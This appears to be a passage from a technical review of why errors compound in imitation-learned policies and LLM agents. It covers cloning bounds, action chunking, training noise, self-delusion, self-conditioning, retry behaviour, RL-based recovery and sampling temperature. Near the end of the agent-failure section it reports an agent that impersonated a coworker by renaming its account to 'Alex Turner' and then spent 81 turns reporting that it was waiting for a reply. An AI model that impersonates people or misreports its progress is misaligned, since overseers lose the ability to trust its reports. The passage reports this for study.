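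Rohatgi and colleagues measure such gaps with the squared Hellinger distance, which compares the probabilities that two policies give to entire runs. It is 0 if the policies are identical and 2 if they have no runs in common. In the driving example, the best available network is 0.01 from the demonstrators. Training on the log loss gives a network about 11 times as far away for 10 turns and about 80 times as far for 100 turns. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, beyond this example, this ratio can grow in proportion to the number of turns even when every candidate model gives a reasonable probability to everything in the data. The ratio can be arbitrarily large when some candidates give zero probability to recorded actions.

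A loss that counted only whether the most likely action was correct would fix the driving example, because the network would learn never to reverse a turn. But for every objective that sums a separate loss for each step, the error grows at least in proportion to T on some problems. This theorem also covers the objectives of methods that query the expert, so labelling more states does not remove this limitation.

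The training data contain enough information to avoid the amplification. A method that compares candidate models on whole sequences keeps the final error within a constant multiple of the best candidate's error, but it requires optimisation that is impractical for large models. Rohatgi and colleagues also studied a simplified language model, in which the scores are a weighted sum of fixed features. Under a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient algorithm gets close to that constant multiple. With a vocabulary of two tokens, an efficient algorithm can reduce the amplification by any fixed factor, such as 10, by using more computation.

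How much this matters for real models depends on how closely they match their demonstrators. No language model of limited size represents all the text on the internet exactly, and a small model trained to imitate a large one has the same problem. A robot's camera may miss something that its human teacher could see or feel. In these cases, a low loss on recorded steps is weak evidence that the model will do well over long runs.

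The theorem describes the worst case, and errors may do less harm in ordinary text. Its bound multiplies the error of the best available model by the horizon, so developers can get the same guarantee for runs about ten times as long if they reduce that error to a tenth by giving the model more capacity or more of the relevant history. The theorem doesn't cover reinforcement learning that scores the results of whole runs, because that does more than add up how well each step matches a demonstration.

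### Small errors in continuous actions

A policy that chooses among buttons or tokens can match the expert's action exactly, but one that sets the force in a robot's leg will practically always be slightly off. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, point out that these small errors undermine both guarantees for cloning. In one of their examples, the average distance between the learned action and the expert's shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but the two are never exactly equal, so the error rate stays at 100%.

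With continuous actions, how far a policy drifts depends on whether small deviations shrink or grow. If a deviation grows by 5% per step, 1 mm becomes 13 cm after 100 steps and 17 metres after 200. Engineers call a system *stable* if deviations die out. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that a cloned policy can make deviations grow exponentially even in stable tasks. In the tasks they construct, deviations fade both when the expert is in control and when the controls follow a fixed schedule that ignores the state.

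The proof uses two systems that look identical in the demonstrations. Each can move in two directions, but the expert moves only in the second and never drifts in the first. Movement in the second direction pushes the system in the first, and the expert cancels this push, so a clone has to cancel it too. In one of the systems, however, the push also kept drift under control, so a policy that copies the expert must correct any drift itself. The two experts would correct drift in opposite ways, but the demonstrations show neither correction because the experts never drift.

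With one choice of constants, each step multiplies the drift by these factors, where a is the policy's response to it:

- |1.2 + a| in one system
- |a − 0.95| in the other

A response of −1.2 removes the drift at once in the first system but more than doubles it at each step in the second. The best compromise, a = −0.125, multiplies the drift by 1.075 at each step in both systems, which makes it more than a thousand times as large after 100 steps. Doing nothing would have been safe, but it would not imitate the expert.

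The result applies to policies that respond smoothly to the current state, with no memory and at most a fixed amount of added randomness. It holds however developers train the policies, even if they know how the task is scored. In simple versions of the problem, a policy with memory can get around the result by using the system's response to its first correction to identify which system it is in. But Simchowitz and colleagues prove that in some systems that are unstable without an expert in control, no method can avoid exponential growth in error using the expert's runs alone.

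They also trained policies on their stable construction. As training went on, the ordinary clone's error on held-out demonstrations fell while its error in actual runs rose. Random controls did worse at first but eventually beat every learned policy, because the system kept damping the random errors. A diffusion policy did better than the ordinary clone, and improved further when it committed to several actions at a time.

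These are worst cases, so they don't conflict with the good results on Walker2d, but they show that a stable task and a low training error are not always enough.

### Action chunks and noisy demonstrations

A policy that uses *action chunking* observes the state, predicts the next several actions, and executes them all before it observes the state again. Robotics developers had already adopted this practice for other reasons when Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) explained, in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, why it can stop errors from compounding.

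In a system that damps deviations by itself, the policy's frequent decisions make them grow. Suppose each decision doubles the current deviation, and the system then shrinks it by 10% per step. If the policy decides at every step, the deviation grows by a factor of 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 per step. With chunks of four actions, the factor is 2 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 1.31 per chunk. With chunks of eight, it is 0.86, so the deviation dies out.

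Zhang and colleagues prove that, at any horizon, chunks above a certain length keep the total error within a constant multiple of the error on the demonstrations. The necessary length grows only slowly as the system becomes harder to control. The proof assumes that the learned policy would be stable in an imagined version of the system, which need not resemble the real one.

The policy has to execute a long chunk of actions, not just predict one. Zhang and colleagues varied the two separately on a difficult simulated task in which a robot arm hangs up a tool. Executing a few more of the predicted actions before taking a new observation raised the success rate sharply, while the number of actions predicted mattered much less. The arm suits this method because the policy only chooses where the hand should go, and a fast low-level controller moves it there and damps small errors on the way.

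Without such a controller, chunking can make performance much worse, as it did on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose joints the policy controls directly. A robot that is about to fall can't wait eight steps for the policy to observe its state again.

For systems like this, Zhang and colleagues change the demonstrations by adding random noise to each of the expert's actions before the robot executes it. The noise pushes the robot slightly off course, and the expert's next actions show how to recover. They record the actions the expert intended, without the noise. In the HalfCheetah tests, high noise levels improved performance with this method but were catastrophic when the noisy actions were recorded instead.

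Their method mixes noisy runs with clean ones. Noisy runs alone don't include the exact path that the undisturbed expert takes, and a policy trained only on them can end up with a lasting error that no amount of data removes. They prove that with an equal mix, the error grows at most linearly with the horizon, provided that the system and the policies respond smoothly and the expert can recover from small disturbances. The noise also puts the examples where they are most useful, because it pushes the robot furthest in the directions in which the policy's own errors would grow fastest.

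On simulated robots, noisy demonstrations worked about as well as DAgger, although the expert performed only once and never saw the learned policy act. On a simulated humanoid, DAgger sometimes did worse because its early policies performed so badly that their runs were of little use. The main drawback of noisy demonstrations is that random jolts, though harmless in a simulator, may be unacceptable when a real robot is handling something fragile.

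### Training noise that only shows up in long runs

Even apparently ideal demonstrations can produce a policy that works only some of the time. In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to make cloning as easy as possible. Their expert for Walker2d was a neural network that always took the same action in the same state. The simulator was deterministic, and the learner could use the same kind of network as the expert. It had 1,000 recorded runs of 1,000 steps each.

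The error on held-out demonstrations fell smoothly during training, but the reward over a full run swung wildly, sometimes between one update and the next. When Block and colleagues made tiny changes to the weights of a policy that walked well, they found good and bad policies close together, with almost the same prediction error.

The swings come from training, where each update uses a small random batch of examples and so moves the weights in a slightly random direction. This hardly affects the prediction of a single action, but over 1,000 steps the walker's movements can magnify the difference. If the walker was already close to losing its balance, a small change determines whether it falls.

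Block and colleagues tried 278 variations of the training procedure. The swings persisted with larger and smaller networks, with transformers, with several standard methods against overfitting, and even with a fresh supply of expert runs at every update. They shrank when each update used 16 times as many examples or when the updates became small early in training, but both made training slower. The best remedy was to keep a running average of the weights:

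new average = (1 − γ) × old average + γ × current weights

With a small γ, the random movements largely cancel out. In every setting tested, averaging reduced the swings without reducing performance, and it added almost no overhead.

This result complicates the horizon-free guarantee without contradicting the theorem. Foster and colleagues analyse the policy that best fits the data, but a real training run stops somewhere near that policy, and for Walker2d that was not close enough. The result also makes choosing a policy harder, because developers can't tell from prediction error which saved versions will fall over and have to run them to find out. The swings were milder on a simulated humanoid and on a four-legged robot.

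Block and colleagues found a similar effect in language models with 270 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. They gave successive versions of a model the same opening, about a boy and a dog who both want a ball, and always took the most likely next token. The loss hardly changed between versions, but the story sometimes changed a lot. For nine updates in a row, the boy and the dog refused to share and fought over the ball. After the next update, they shared it and a girl came to join them. Two updates later, the ball had rolled into a pit, and a friendly frog jumped out with it.

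The experiment shows that long outputs are sensitive, but it doesn't show that they get worse, because neither ending is an error and Block and colleagues did not score the stories. Once the first few words differ, each version of the model continues from its own text.

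## When a model takes its own past actions as evidence

A model that continues from its own text can go wrong even when it predicts its demonstrators perfectly. Suppose a building has two doors, and each day one of them, chosen at random, sets off an alarm. Every morning a supervisor tells the guards which door is safe, and they open it and walk straight through. A log records which door they opened and what happened next, but leaves out the supervisor's message. It shows that they opened the left door on half the days and the right door on the other half, and never set off an alarm.

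A perfect predictor trained on this log gives each door a probability of 50%. Once its input shows that a guard opened the left door, it correctly predicts with certainty that the guard will walk through safely. When the model itself acts, it picks a door at random and is wrong half the time. But its input then contains an opened door, just like the log, so whichever door it picked, it walks through and predicts with certainty that no alarm will sound.

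More data would not help, because the model already matches the log exactly. The policy also has not reached unfamiliar states, since the log contains the same input many times.

### Observing an action and choosing one

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, describe this problem using two boxes, one with a prize inside and the other with a frog, and call it *self-delusion*. A guard's choice is evidence about the doors because the guard knew which one was safe. The model's choice came from a random draw, so it gives no information about them. In the notation of causal inference, do(left) means choosing "left" without using the hidden information:

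P(left door is safe | left) = 1

P(left door is safe | do(left)) = 1/2

In general, let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o the observation that follows. The correct way to update depends on who chose the action:

- If an informed demonstrator chose it, P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a).
- If the model chose it, P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a).

The extra factor, P(a | θ), is the probability that a demonstrator who knew θ would have taken the action. A model trained only to predict the log includes this factor for every action in its input, including the actions it took itself.

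The false evidence from a model's own actions can outweigh real feedback. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines, one that pays out 75% of the time and four that pay out 25% of the time. An expert who knows the best machine picks it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. When a model that imitates this expert chooses a machine, it multiplies its odds that this machine is the best one, compared with any other, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. A loss should divide those odds by 3. So after playing a machine and losing, the model doubles its odds that the machine is the best one.

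In two of three sample runs, the imitator settled on a wrong machine. In one of those two, it played the same machine in 19 of 20 rounds, although it won only five times. When the program left out the extra factor, the imitator was mostly choosing the best machine by the end of all three runs.

Ortega and colleagues train a policy to leave out this factor by letting it act while an expert who knows the hidden fact labels each step with the action they would take next. After the policy opens a door, the expert would walk through on half of the days and back out on the others, so the policy learns that its own choice is not evidence about the hidden fact. The procedure resembles DAgger, but DAgger's advantage shrinks as a clone becomes more accurate, whereas here even a perfect clone needs the expert's labels. Recorded runs cannot replace the expert, because if a guard opened the right-hand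 door one day, the log doesn't show what the guard would have done after opening the left-hand one.

The problem disappears when the input reveals the hidden fact, for example through a green light above the safe door. For this reason, Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible in many domains. For a language model, the risk is greatest when the prompt leaves out something the writers of similar text would have known.

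### Guessing instead of asking

Suppose the guards could also phone the supervisor to check. They never do, because they already know the answer, so a clone never phones either. If a safe passage earns 1 point, an alarm loses 10 and a call loses 0.1, the clone averages 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 10 = −4.5 points. Phoning first would earn 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Even the training that removes self-delusion would not teach the clone to phone, because the expert's labels never include a call.

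Leo Gao's post *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* describes the general pattern. A model trained to imitate demonstrators asks questions as often as they did, even if it knows much less. When the demonstrators relied on a fact the model lacks, it in effect picks a plausible value at random and acts as confidently as if it had observed that value. Gao links this to GPT-2 and GPT-3 making up facts. Developers can put more information into the prompt, but the model doesn't warn them if they leave something out.

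The reverse mismatch occurs when a model has more information than its demonstrators, because it will produce questions it doesn't need answered. A mismatch can also arise when both have the same information. If people use a calculator for sums they find hard, a clone will use one for those sums too, whether or not it needs one.

Reinforcement learning can correct this, because a policy earns more reward if it asks when it is uncertain. In the example, training can reinforce phoning only if the policy tries it at least occasionally. Gao adds that a policy may learn to exploit flaws in the reward. Developers often limit such exploitation with a penalty for moving away from the cloned policy, but the usual penalty discourages better calibration as much as any other change.

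### Past errors that cause new ones

Sinha and colleagues found a related effect in a task with no hidden facts. They gave language models a dictionary that assigned a number from −99 to 99 to each of 100 common words. Each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running sum. The model only had to carry out a plan set by the words it received, using a dictionary that contained all the knowledge it needed.

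The models had to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, the chance would have been 86%.

Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn separately, counting it as correct if the model added the right number to its previous sum, even if that sum was wrong. This accuracy fell as the runs went on, so the models were making new mistakes more often as well as carrying old ones forward.

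To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, varied how many were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, any decline since the first turn must come from the length of the input. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose, an effect they call *self-conditioning*.

A possible explanation is that next-token training teaches a model to continue text the way it began. Someone who has made many arithmetic mistakes will probably make more, so a good predictor should predict more. As with the guards, the model infers something about the author from the author's past actions, but here the model itself wrote the earlier text.

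Larger models performed better on long histories, but not on histories that contained errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they still got worse as the share of errors in it increased.

Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have made them less likely to continue a pattern. Removing their earlier reasoning from the input may also have helped, because each turn then started afresh. Asking ordinary Gemma3 models to reason step by step did not remove the effect. Instructions to recheck earlier answers gave mixed results because the checks used up the available input length and sometimes contained errors themselves.

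Showing the model only its most recent turns was more effective. This works for a running sum, where the model needs only the last total, but many tasks depend on older information.

Sinha and colleagues also read published records of failed agent runs and judged that about 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. They caution that judging whether a step in such a run is correct is often subjective.

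GPT-5's result of 2,176 additions, mentioned earlier, came from a separate single-turn test in the same 2025 study, so it does not show how the model would respond to errors in its previous answers. Later models still struggle with long tasks of other kinds. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) reports success rates of 47% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 44% for GPT-6.1 Sol on command-line tasks made up of successive segments. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), where models write code for 3D worlds, GPT-6 Astra's scores at 13 steps fell to roughly a fifth of those on short tasks. Its scores fell much less when it ran inside OpenAI's Codex software. Neither result shows how much of the decline comes from self-conditioning, because longer tasks may also contain harder steps.

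### Retrying after a failure

Agent software usually leaves a failed action in the history, along with the error message, so that the model can learn from it. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, found that this can make small models more likely to repeat the failed action. Across six models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, the average probability of the failed call among four candidates rose from 6% before the attempt to 54% after it.

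Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement. The text of the failed call alone accounted for 83% of the increase, so the main cause was copying the call rather than failing to understand the message. Telling the models not to repeat the call did not help, but replacing it with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect.

Deleting the failed attempt completely made exact repeats more common, because a policy that always takes its most likely action repeats itself when given the same input. *Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) nevertheless recommends clearing the history, based on a model in which a failed attempt raises the error rate of the next. When fitted to results on SWE-bench Verified (a set of real programming problems), the model gives a per-step error rate 7.1 times as high after a failure. Independent attempts would have solved 98.6%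 of the problems within three tries, but the actual attempts solved 81.2%. This gap is weak evidence for the model, because it could also arise if some problems were much harder than others.

### Decline caused by length alone

A long input can cause errors even when it contains no earlier mistakes. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a 400-step ledger task with reasoning turned off. At each step the model had to process a record, spot any duplicate of an earlier one and increase a counter by 1. It never got the counter wrong in 8,000 steps. When Serval inserted irrelevant text before each step, the counter failed in all 20 runs.

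Serval also added 10 to a correct counter value in the model's own history. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. By Sinha and colleagues' measure, each later step would be correct, since the model still added 1 every time. When Serval put a reminder of the true value before each message, the model returned to the right count within two steps.

*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) found that length and past errors separately affected accuracy in long written answers. Changing the accuracy of the earlier text changed the accuracy of the later text, and longer text led to more errors even when the share of earlier errors was the same.

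The two causes need different remedies. Shortening the input reduces the effect of length, but what remains may still contain errors. *LEAD* (2026) found that separating the steps of a puzzle from one another improved reliability more than limiting input length alone. MAKER applied the same principle by giving each move of the Towers of Hanoi to a new model call.

Removing too much from a model's input can also make a run fail. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had gpt-oss-120b calculate a cryptographic hash through 196 tool calls, each of which depended on earlier results. With one provider, 21 of the 34 runs that produced an answer got it right. Another 71 produced no answer, though some of these were aborted development runs. When the software removed the model's earlier reasoning from its input, the success rate fell sharply. The Qwen3 reasoning models in the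 running-sum task did well without their earlier reasoning, but the previous answer contained everything they needed.

### Learning from the model's own mistakes

In cloning, the histories come from demonstrators, but reinforcement learning can use histories produced by the model's own actions. In a common method, GRPO, the model attempts the same task several times and a program scores each result. Training then makes the actions in better-than-average runs more likely and those in worse runs less likely. For example, if the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each successful run is 0.75 above average and each failed run is 0.25 below.

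Training on the model's own runs removes the false evidence in the two-door example. In those runs, the door the model opened is safe only half the time, so walking straight through sets off many alarms and earns a poor average reward. The runs also contain the model's mistakes, so if it enters a wrong command, notices, fixes the problem and succeeds, training makes the fix more likely.

Training makes the wrong command more likely too, because GRPO gives every action in a run the same credit. Across many runs, the command becomes less likely only if it lowers the chance of success. Training therefore does little to reduce a mistake that the model nearly always repairs.

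Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) reported results consistent with this in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* They compared Qwen3-4B before and after GRPO training by giving both versions the same histories and scoring their next actions on a programming benchmark and in FrozenLake, a small grid game.

| | Programming | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model's action was better, all histories | 46.8% | 42.8% |
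| Trained model's action was better, after an error | 67.3% | 65.7% |
| Success after an error, before training | 22.9% | 38.6% |
| Success after an error, with training | 38.5% | 51.3% |

The trained model was slightly worse on a typical step but much better at recovering from errors. On the programming task, its success over whole runs rose during training while the average quality of its individual steps fell. Its advantage shrank or disappeared when it had only a few turns to finish. Better recovery does not make up for a worse first action when an agent can send money or delete records.

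These tests show that training on whole runs can teach a model to correct errors, but the tests covered only one small model and errors that the researchers inserted. *ReTerm* (2026) warns that such errors may differ from the ones agents make themselves, and instead trains command-line agents to recover from states that their own failed attempts produced.

Ordinary training may also provide few successful corrections to learn from. *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation* (2026) creates more by appending a correct attempt to a wrong one, so that the second reads as a correction of the first. Eight attempts, four wrong and four correct, can supply 16 such pairs.

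### Errors that persist in long runs

How often agents repair their errors varies widely between studies. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors in runs by models from 2025 and early 2026. The agents repaired 54.8% of their errors on desktop tasks and 32.8% on web tasks, typically within two or three steps. On desktop tasks where all three models tested made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 43.8% and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 64.4%. In *ReflectPO* (2026), the much smaller Qwen3-8B recovered from 18.7% of its wrong steps on two tool-use benchmarks.

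In Duan and colleagues' data, agents succeeded more often only when they repaired every error. They completed 60.0% of those runs, compared with 18.0% of runs in which they repaired some errors and 20.6% of runs in which they repaired none. These figures don't show that repair caused the success, since easier tasks may make both repair and success more likely.

A repaired error may even help an agent repair later ones. After repairing one error, an agent repaired 76.0% of later errors of the same type, but only 47.5% of those of a different type. The agent may have reused its earlier solution, although some types of error may also just be easier to repair.

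In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had people label every step in 1,000 runs. Between 32% and 65% of the steps in failed runs were wrong, depending on the benchmark, compared with 4% to 14% in successful runs. The labels also count later steps that depend on an uncorrected error as wrong, so these percentages are not rates of new mistakes.

In failed runs, the decisive error often comes early. *Failure as a Process* (2026) places it at a median of step 7 in 1,184 failed coding runs, with the first visible sign of failure at around step 16. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) found that, in 47 failed coding runs, the point of no return came a median of 6 steps after the decisive error. If the two sets of runs are comparable, the first visible sign often comes after the point of no return.

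Agents also need to act on the warnings. *ASIWorld* (2026), which tests agents in a survival game, found that most eventually recovered from explicit errors but lost track of details when no error message prompted them. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the agents' mistaken belief before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample leaves out runs that agents rescued.

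Wang and colleagues also describe an agent that had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for Alex to reply.

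## What sampling temperature does to one step and to a whole sequence

Each error rate in the previous sections applies at one sampling temperature. By changing the temperature, an operator can change the error rate, sometimes by a factor of a thousand, without retraining the model.

### One step

Since the softmax formula makes each probability proportional to the exponential of its score, dividing the scores by τ has the same effect as raising the model's original probabilities to the power 1/τ and rescaling them to sum to 1:

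p_i(τ) = p_i^(1/τ) / Σ_j p_j^(1/τ)

With only two options, the formula raises the odds between them to the power 1/τ. If the coding agent deletes a stray file with probability 0.1% at τ = 1, the odds of a deletion are 1 to 999. Lowering τ to 0.5 squares the odds, to about 1 to a million. Raising τ to 2 takes their square root, which is about 1 to 32.

| Temperature | Chance of a deletion per step | Chance of at least one in 1,000 steps |
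|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 0.005% | 5% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 1.2 | 0.3% | 96% |
| 1.5 | 1% | 99.995% |
| 2 | 3% | almost 100% |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7 looks like a small change, but it cuts the deletion rate to about a twentieth.

The table treats a deletion as a single draw, but a real tool call takes many tokens. If a deletion requires three unlikely choices in a row, each with a probability of 10%, its probability is again 0.1% at temperature 1, but it becomes 0.0002% at τ = 0.5 and 1.6% at τ = 2. Temperature still changes the rate in the same direction, but by less than with a single draw.

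### Many unlikely options at once

A language model samples each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands or more, and softmax never gives any of them a probability of exactly zero. Suppose one sensible token has a probability of 99.9%, and 100,000 nonsensical ones share the remaining 0.1% equally. Each nonsensical token then has a probability of one in 100 million.

At temperature 1, 100,000 nonsensical tokens with a combined probability of 0.1% are no worse than a single bad option at 0.1%. Above 1, the tiny probability of each token grows by a large factor, and these increases add up. At τ = 1.5, the nonsensical tokens together take about 32% of the probability, compared with 1% for a single bad option. At τ = 2, they take 91%.

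In general, if N equally unlikely options share a given probability, their combined odds are those of a single option multiplied by

N^(1 − 1/τ)

For 100,000 tokens, this factor is 1 at τ = 1, about 46 at τ = 1.5 and about 316 at τ = 2. At τ = 0.5 it is 1/100,000, so lowering the temperature suppresses a large group of unlikely tokens even more than a single one.

The factor explains why text can become incoherent over a narrow range of temperatures. In this example, the nonsensical tokens get 2% of the probability at τ = 1.2, 7% at 1.3 and 50% at 1.6. At 7%, the model writes a nonsensical token about once every 15 tokens, and each one stays in its input and makes the next prediction harder. Real models spread their probability less evenly, so the temperature at which they fail varies.

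Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, called this large group of tokens the "unreliable tail". They argued that GPT-2 wrote incoherent text even at temperature 1 because the tail's total probability was too high. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Top-nσ*, found that most tokens' scores formed a bell curve, which they interpreted as noise, while a few plausible tokens scored far higher. Raising the temperature narrows the gap between the two groups.

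### Removing options before the draw

Truncation samplers cut off this tail, and four common rules cut it at different points. To compare them, we can use five options with probabilities of 60%, 25%, 10%, 4% and 1%. At temperature 2, these become 41%, 26%, 17%, 11% and 5%.

| Rule | Options it keeps | Number kept at τ = 1 | Number kept at τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, with k = 3 | The k most likely | 3 | 3 |
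| Top-p, with p = 0.9 | The smallest group of most likely options with a total probability of at least p | 3 | 4 |
| Min-p, with a threshold of 0.1 | Those at least a tenth as likely as the top option | 3 | 5 |
| Top-nσ, with n = 1 | Those with scores within n standard deviations of the highest score | 2 | 2 |

The last column assumes that the program applies the temperature first and then truncates. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (Roush, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three widely used programs, Hugging Face Transformers, vLLM and SGLang, do this by default. Another, llama.cpp, truncates first, so every rule keeps the same options as at temperature 1, and the temperature only shifts probability among them.

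The order matters most for top-p. In the example with 100,000 nonsensical tokens, top-p at 0.9 keeps only the sensible token if truncation comes first. If the program applies a temperature of 2 first, the sensible token has only 9% of the probability, and top-p has to add about 89,000 nonsensical tokens to reach 90%. Roush and colleagues found a similar effect at one point in a story by Llama-3.1-8B, where raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increased the number of tokens top-p kept from 4 to 51,845.

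Min-p, which Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Turning Up the Heat*, loosens more slowly. With a threshold m, applying the temperature first means that an option survives if

p_i / p_max ≥ m^τ

where p_max is the probability of the likeliest option. With m = 0.1, an option needs a tenth of the top probability at τ = 1, a hundredth at τ = 2 and a thousandth at τ = 3. The nonsensical tokens in the example would not pass until the temperature reached 8.

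For top-nσ, the order makes no difference. It keeps an option with score z_i if

z_i ≥ z_max − nσ

where z_max is the highest score and σ is the standard deviation of all the scores. Dividing every score by τ also divides z_max and σ by τ, so both sides of the inequality shrink by the same factor and the same options pass. Top-k also keeps the same options at every temperature, because dividing the scores by τ doesn't change their order. But it always keeps k of them, even when only one makes sense. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) describes another rule that temperature does not affect, which cuts where the sorted scores drop most steeply, with the drops measured relative to the full range of scores.

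The order matters much less at ordinary temperatures. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, compared both orders for top-p and min-p at temperatures of 0.7 and 1, and found that accuracy differed by at most 4 percentage points.

*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) also gives a theoretical argument for truncation. It proves that removing tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining token has a nonzero true probability. This rules out nonsense but not unwanted actions, because if demonstrators delete a stray file once in a thousand steps, that action has a nonzero true probability too.

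Truncation can still stop some unwanted actions. At temperature 1, min-p with a threshold of 0.1 removes a deletion that has a 0.1% chance in a single draw. It does not remove a deletion that has the same overall chance but takes three choices of 10% each, because each choice is more than a tenth as likely as the 90% alternative. Min-p can also remove a rare action that the policy needs, such as phoning the supervisor to check which door is safe.

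### Low temperature as a majority vote

Lowering the temperature can make a policy better than every demonstrator it learned from. Suppose five chess players contribute equally to the training data. Each knows the best move in a different fifth of all positions, and elsewhere picks at random from ten possible moves. In any position, the best move then has a probability of

1/5 × 100% + 4/5 × 10% = 28%

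and each of the other nine has 8%. A perfect predictor sampled at temperature 1 plays the best move 28% of the time, which is no better than any of the players. At τ = 0.5 it does so 58% of the time, and at τ = 0 it always does. The player who knows the answer adds a full vote to the best move, while the other four scatter theirs.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove this more generally for demonstrators who contribute equally in every state. A perfect predictor sampled at temperature 1 earns the average of their rewards, so it can't beat the best demonstrator. At a low enough temperature, it can if and only if always taking the most common action would. It can even beat a single demonstrator this way, if that demonstrator usually acts correctly and otherwise acts at random.

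Zhang and colleagues tested the idea by training models on records of human chess games. Models that saw only players rated up to 1,000 or 1,300 reached a rating of around 1,500 when sampled at a temperature close to 0. Most of the improvement came from a small share of positions, which fits the idea that the vote removes occasional blunders. A model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them. They think this is because its training data were less varied, and they confirmed that the data were less varied for common positions.

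The same effect can help a return-conditioned policy. In the earlier example with actions A and B, a policy conditioned on a return of 10 chose the better action, B, only two thirds of the time. At temperature 0 it would always choose B, which would raise its success rate from 28% to 40%.

### When the most common action is wrong

A majority vote among the demonstrators fails when they share a mistake, or when one expert knows better than the majority. In those cases, low temperature makes the policy follow the majority every time.

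Suppose the coding agent deletes a file only in one unusual situation, which makes up 0.1% of its calls, and does so 60% of the time in that situation. At temperature 1, the overall deletion rate is 0.06% per call. It rises to 0.07% at τ = 0.5 and to 0.1% at τ = 0, where the agent deletes a file every time the situation occurs. If the deletions were instead spread evenly over all calls, lowering the temperature would almost eliminate them. Measuring the rate at two temperatures would help an operator tell these cases apart.

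A wrong action can also become the most likely one if the model divides the right action's probability among several actions it can't tell apart. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) study a puzzle in which a walker reaches a junction with five exits, only one of which leads to the goal. In the training data, walkers take the correct exit 70% of the time and return to the start 30% of the time. Returning is easy to learn, but identifying the correct exit is hard. A model that can't tell the exits apart gives each one a probability of 14% (70% / 5), so returning to the start, at 30%, becomes the most likely single action.

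| Temperature | Returns to the start | Takes the correct exit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 10% |
| 1 | 30% | 14% |
| 2 | 23% | 15% |

At temperature 0, this model goes back and forth between the start and the junction forever. A higher temperature breaks the loop but barely improves the choice of exit, because temperature never changes the ranking of the options and the model gives all five exits the same score. Pipis and colleagues describe temperature as a stopgap because a small transformer they trained on a variant of this puzzle took an average of 67 steps at temperature 1, while a perfect learner would have taken 25.

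Loops can arise even when the model has learned almost the right probabilities. In another version of the puzzle, walkers choose an exit at random and return to the start if they reach a dead end. A perfect predictor gives each exit a probability of 20%, but a real one might give one exit slightly more, and it tends to be the same exit on every visit. This has little effect at temperature 1, because the walker soon tries the other exits. At temperature 0, the walker can keep returning to the same dead end. The trained transformer reached the goal in 44% of runs at temperature 0 and in about 99% at the higher temperatures tested.

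Once a loop has started, it can strengthen itself. Holtzman and colleagues found that, for most phrases they tried, GPT-2 gave a phrase a higher probability each time it was repeated. Low temperature makes a loop even harder to escape. If a model has a 10% chance of leaving a loop at each repetition, it leaves after 10 repetitions on average. At τ = 0.5, the chance falls to 1.2% and the average rises to 82 repetitions.

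Lowering the temperature also makes repeated attempts less useful. Suppose a policy has a 40% chance of choosing an approach that works and a 60% chance of choosing one that doesn't. At temperature 1, at least one of five independent attempts succeeds 92% of the time. At temperature 0, the policy makes the same wrong choice in all five. Voting on each step, as in MAKER, needs some variation between samples for the same reason.

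Nor can temperature repair a bad request. If the requested return lies outside the training data, cooling only makes the policy follow the network's untrained ranking of the actions more consistently. For a request within the data, the reweighting formula gives

π(a | s, g) at temperature τ ∝ [β(a | s) × P(g | s, a)]^(1/τ)

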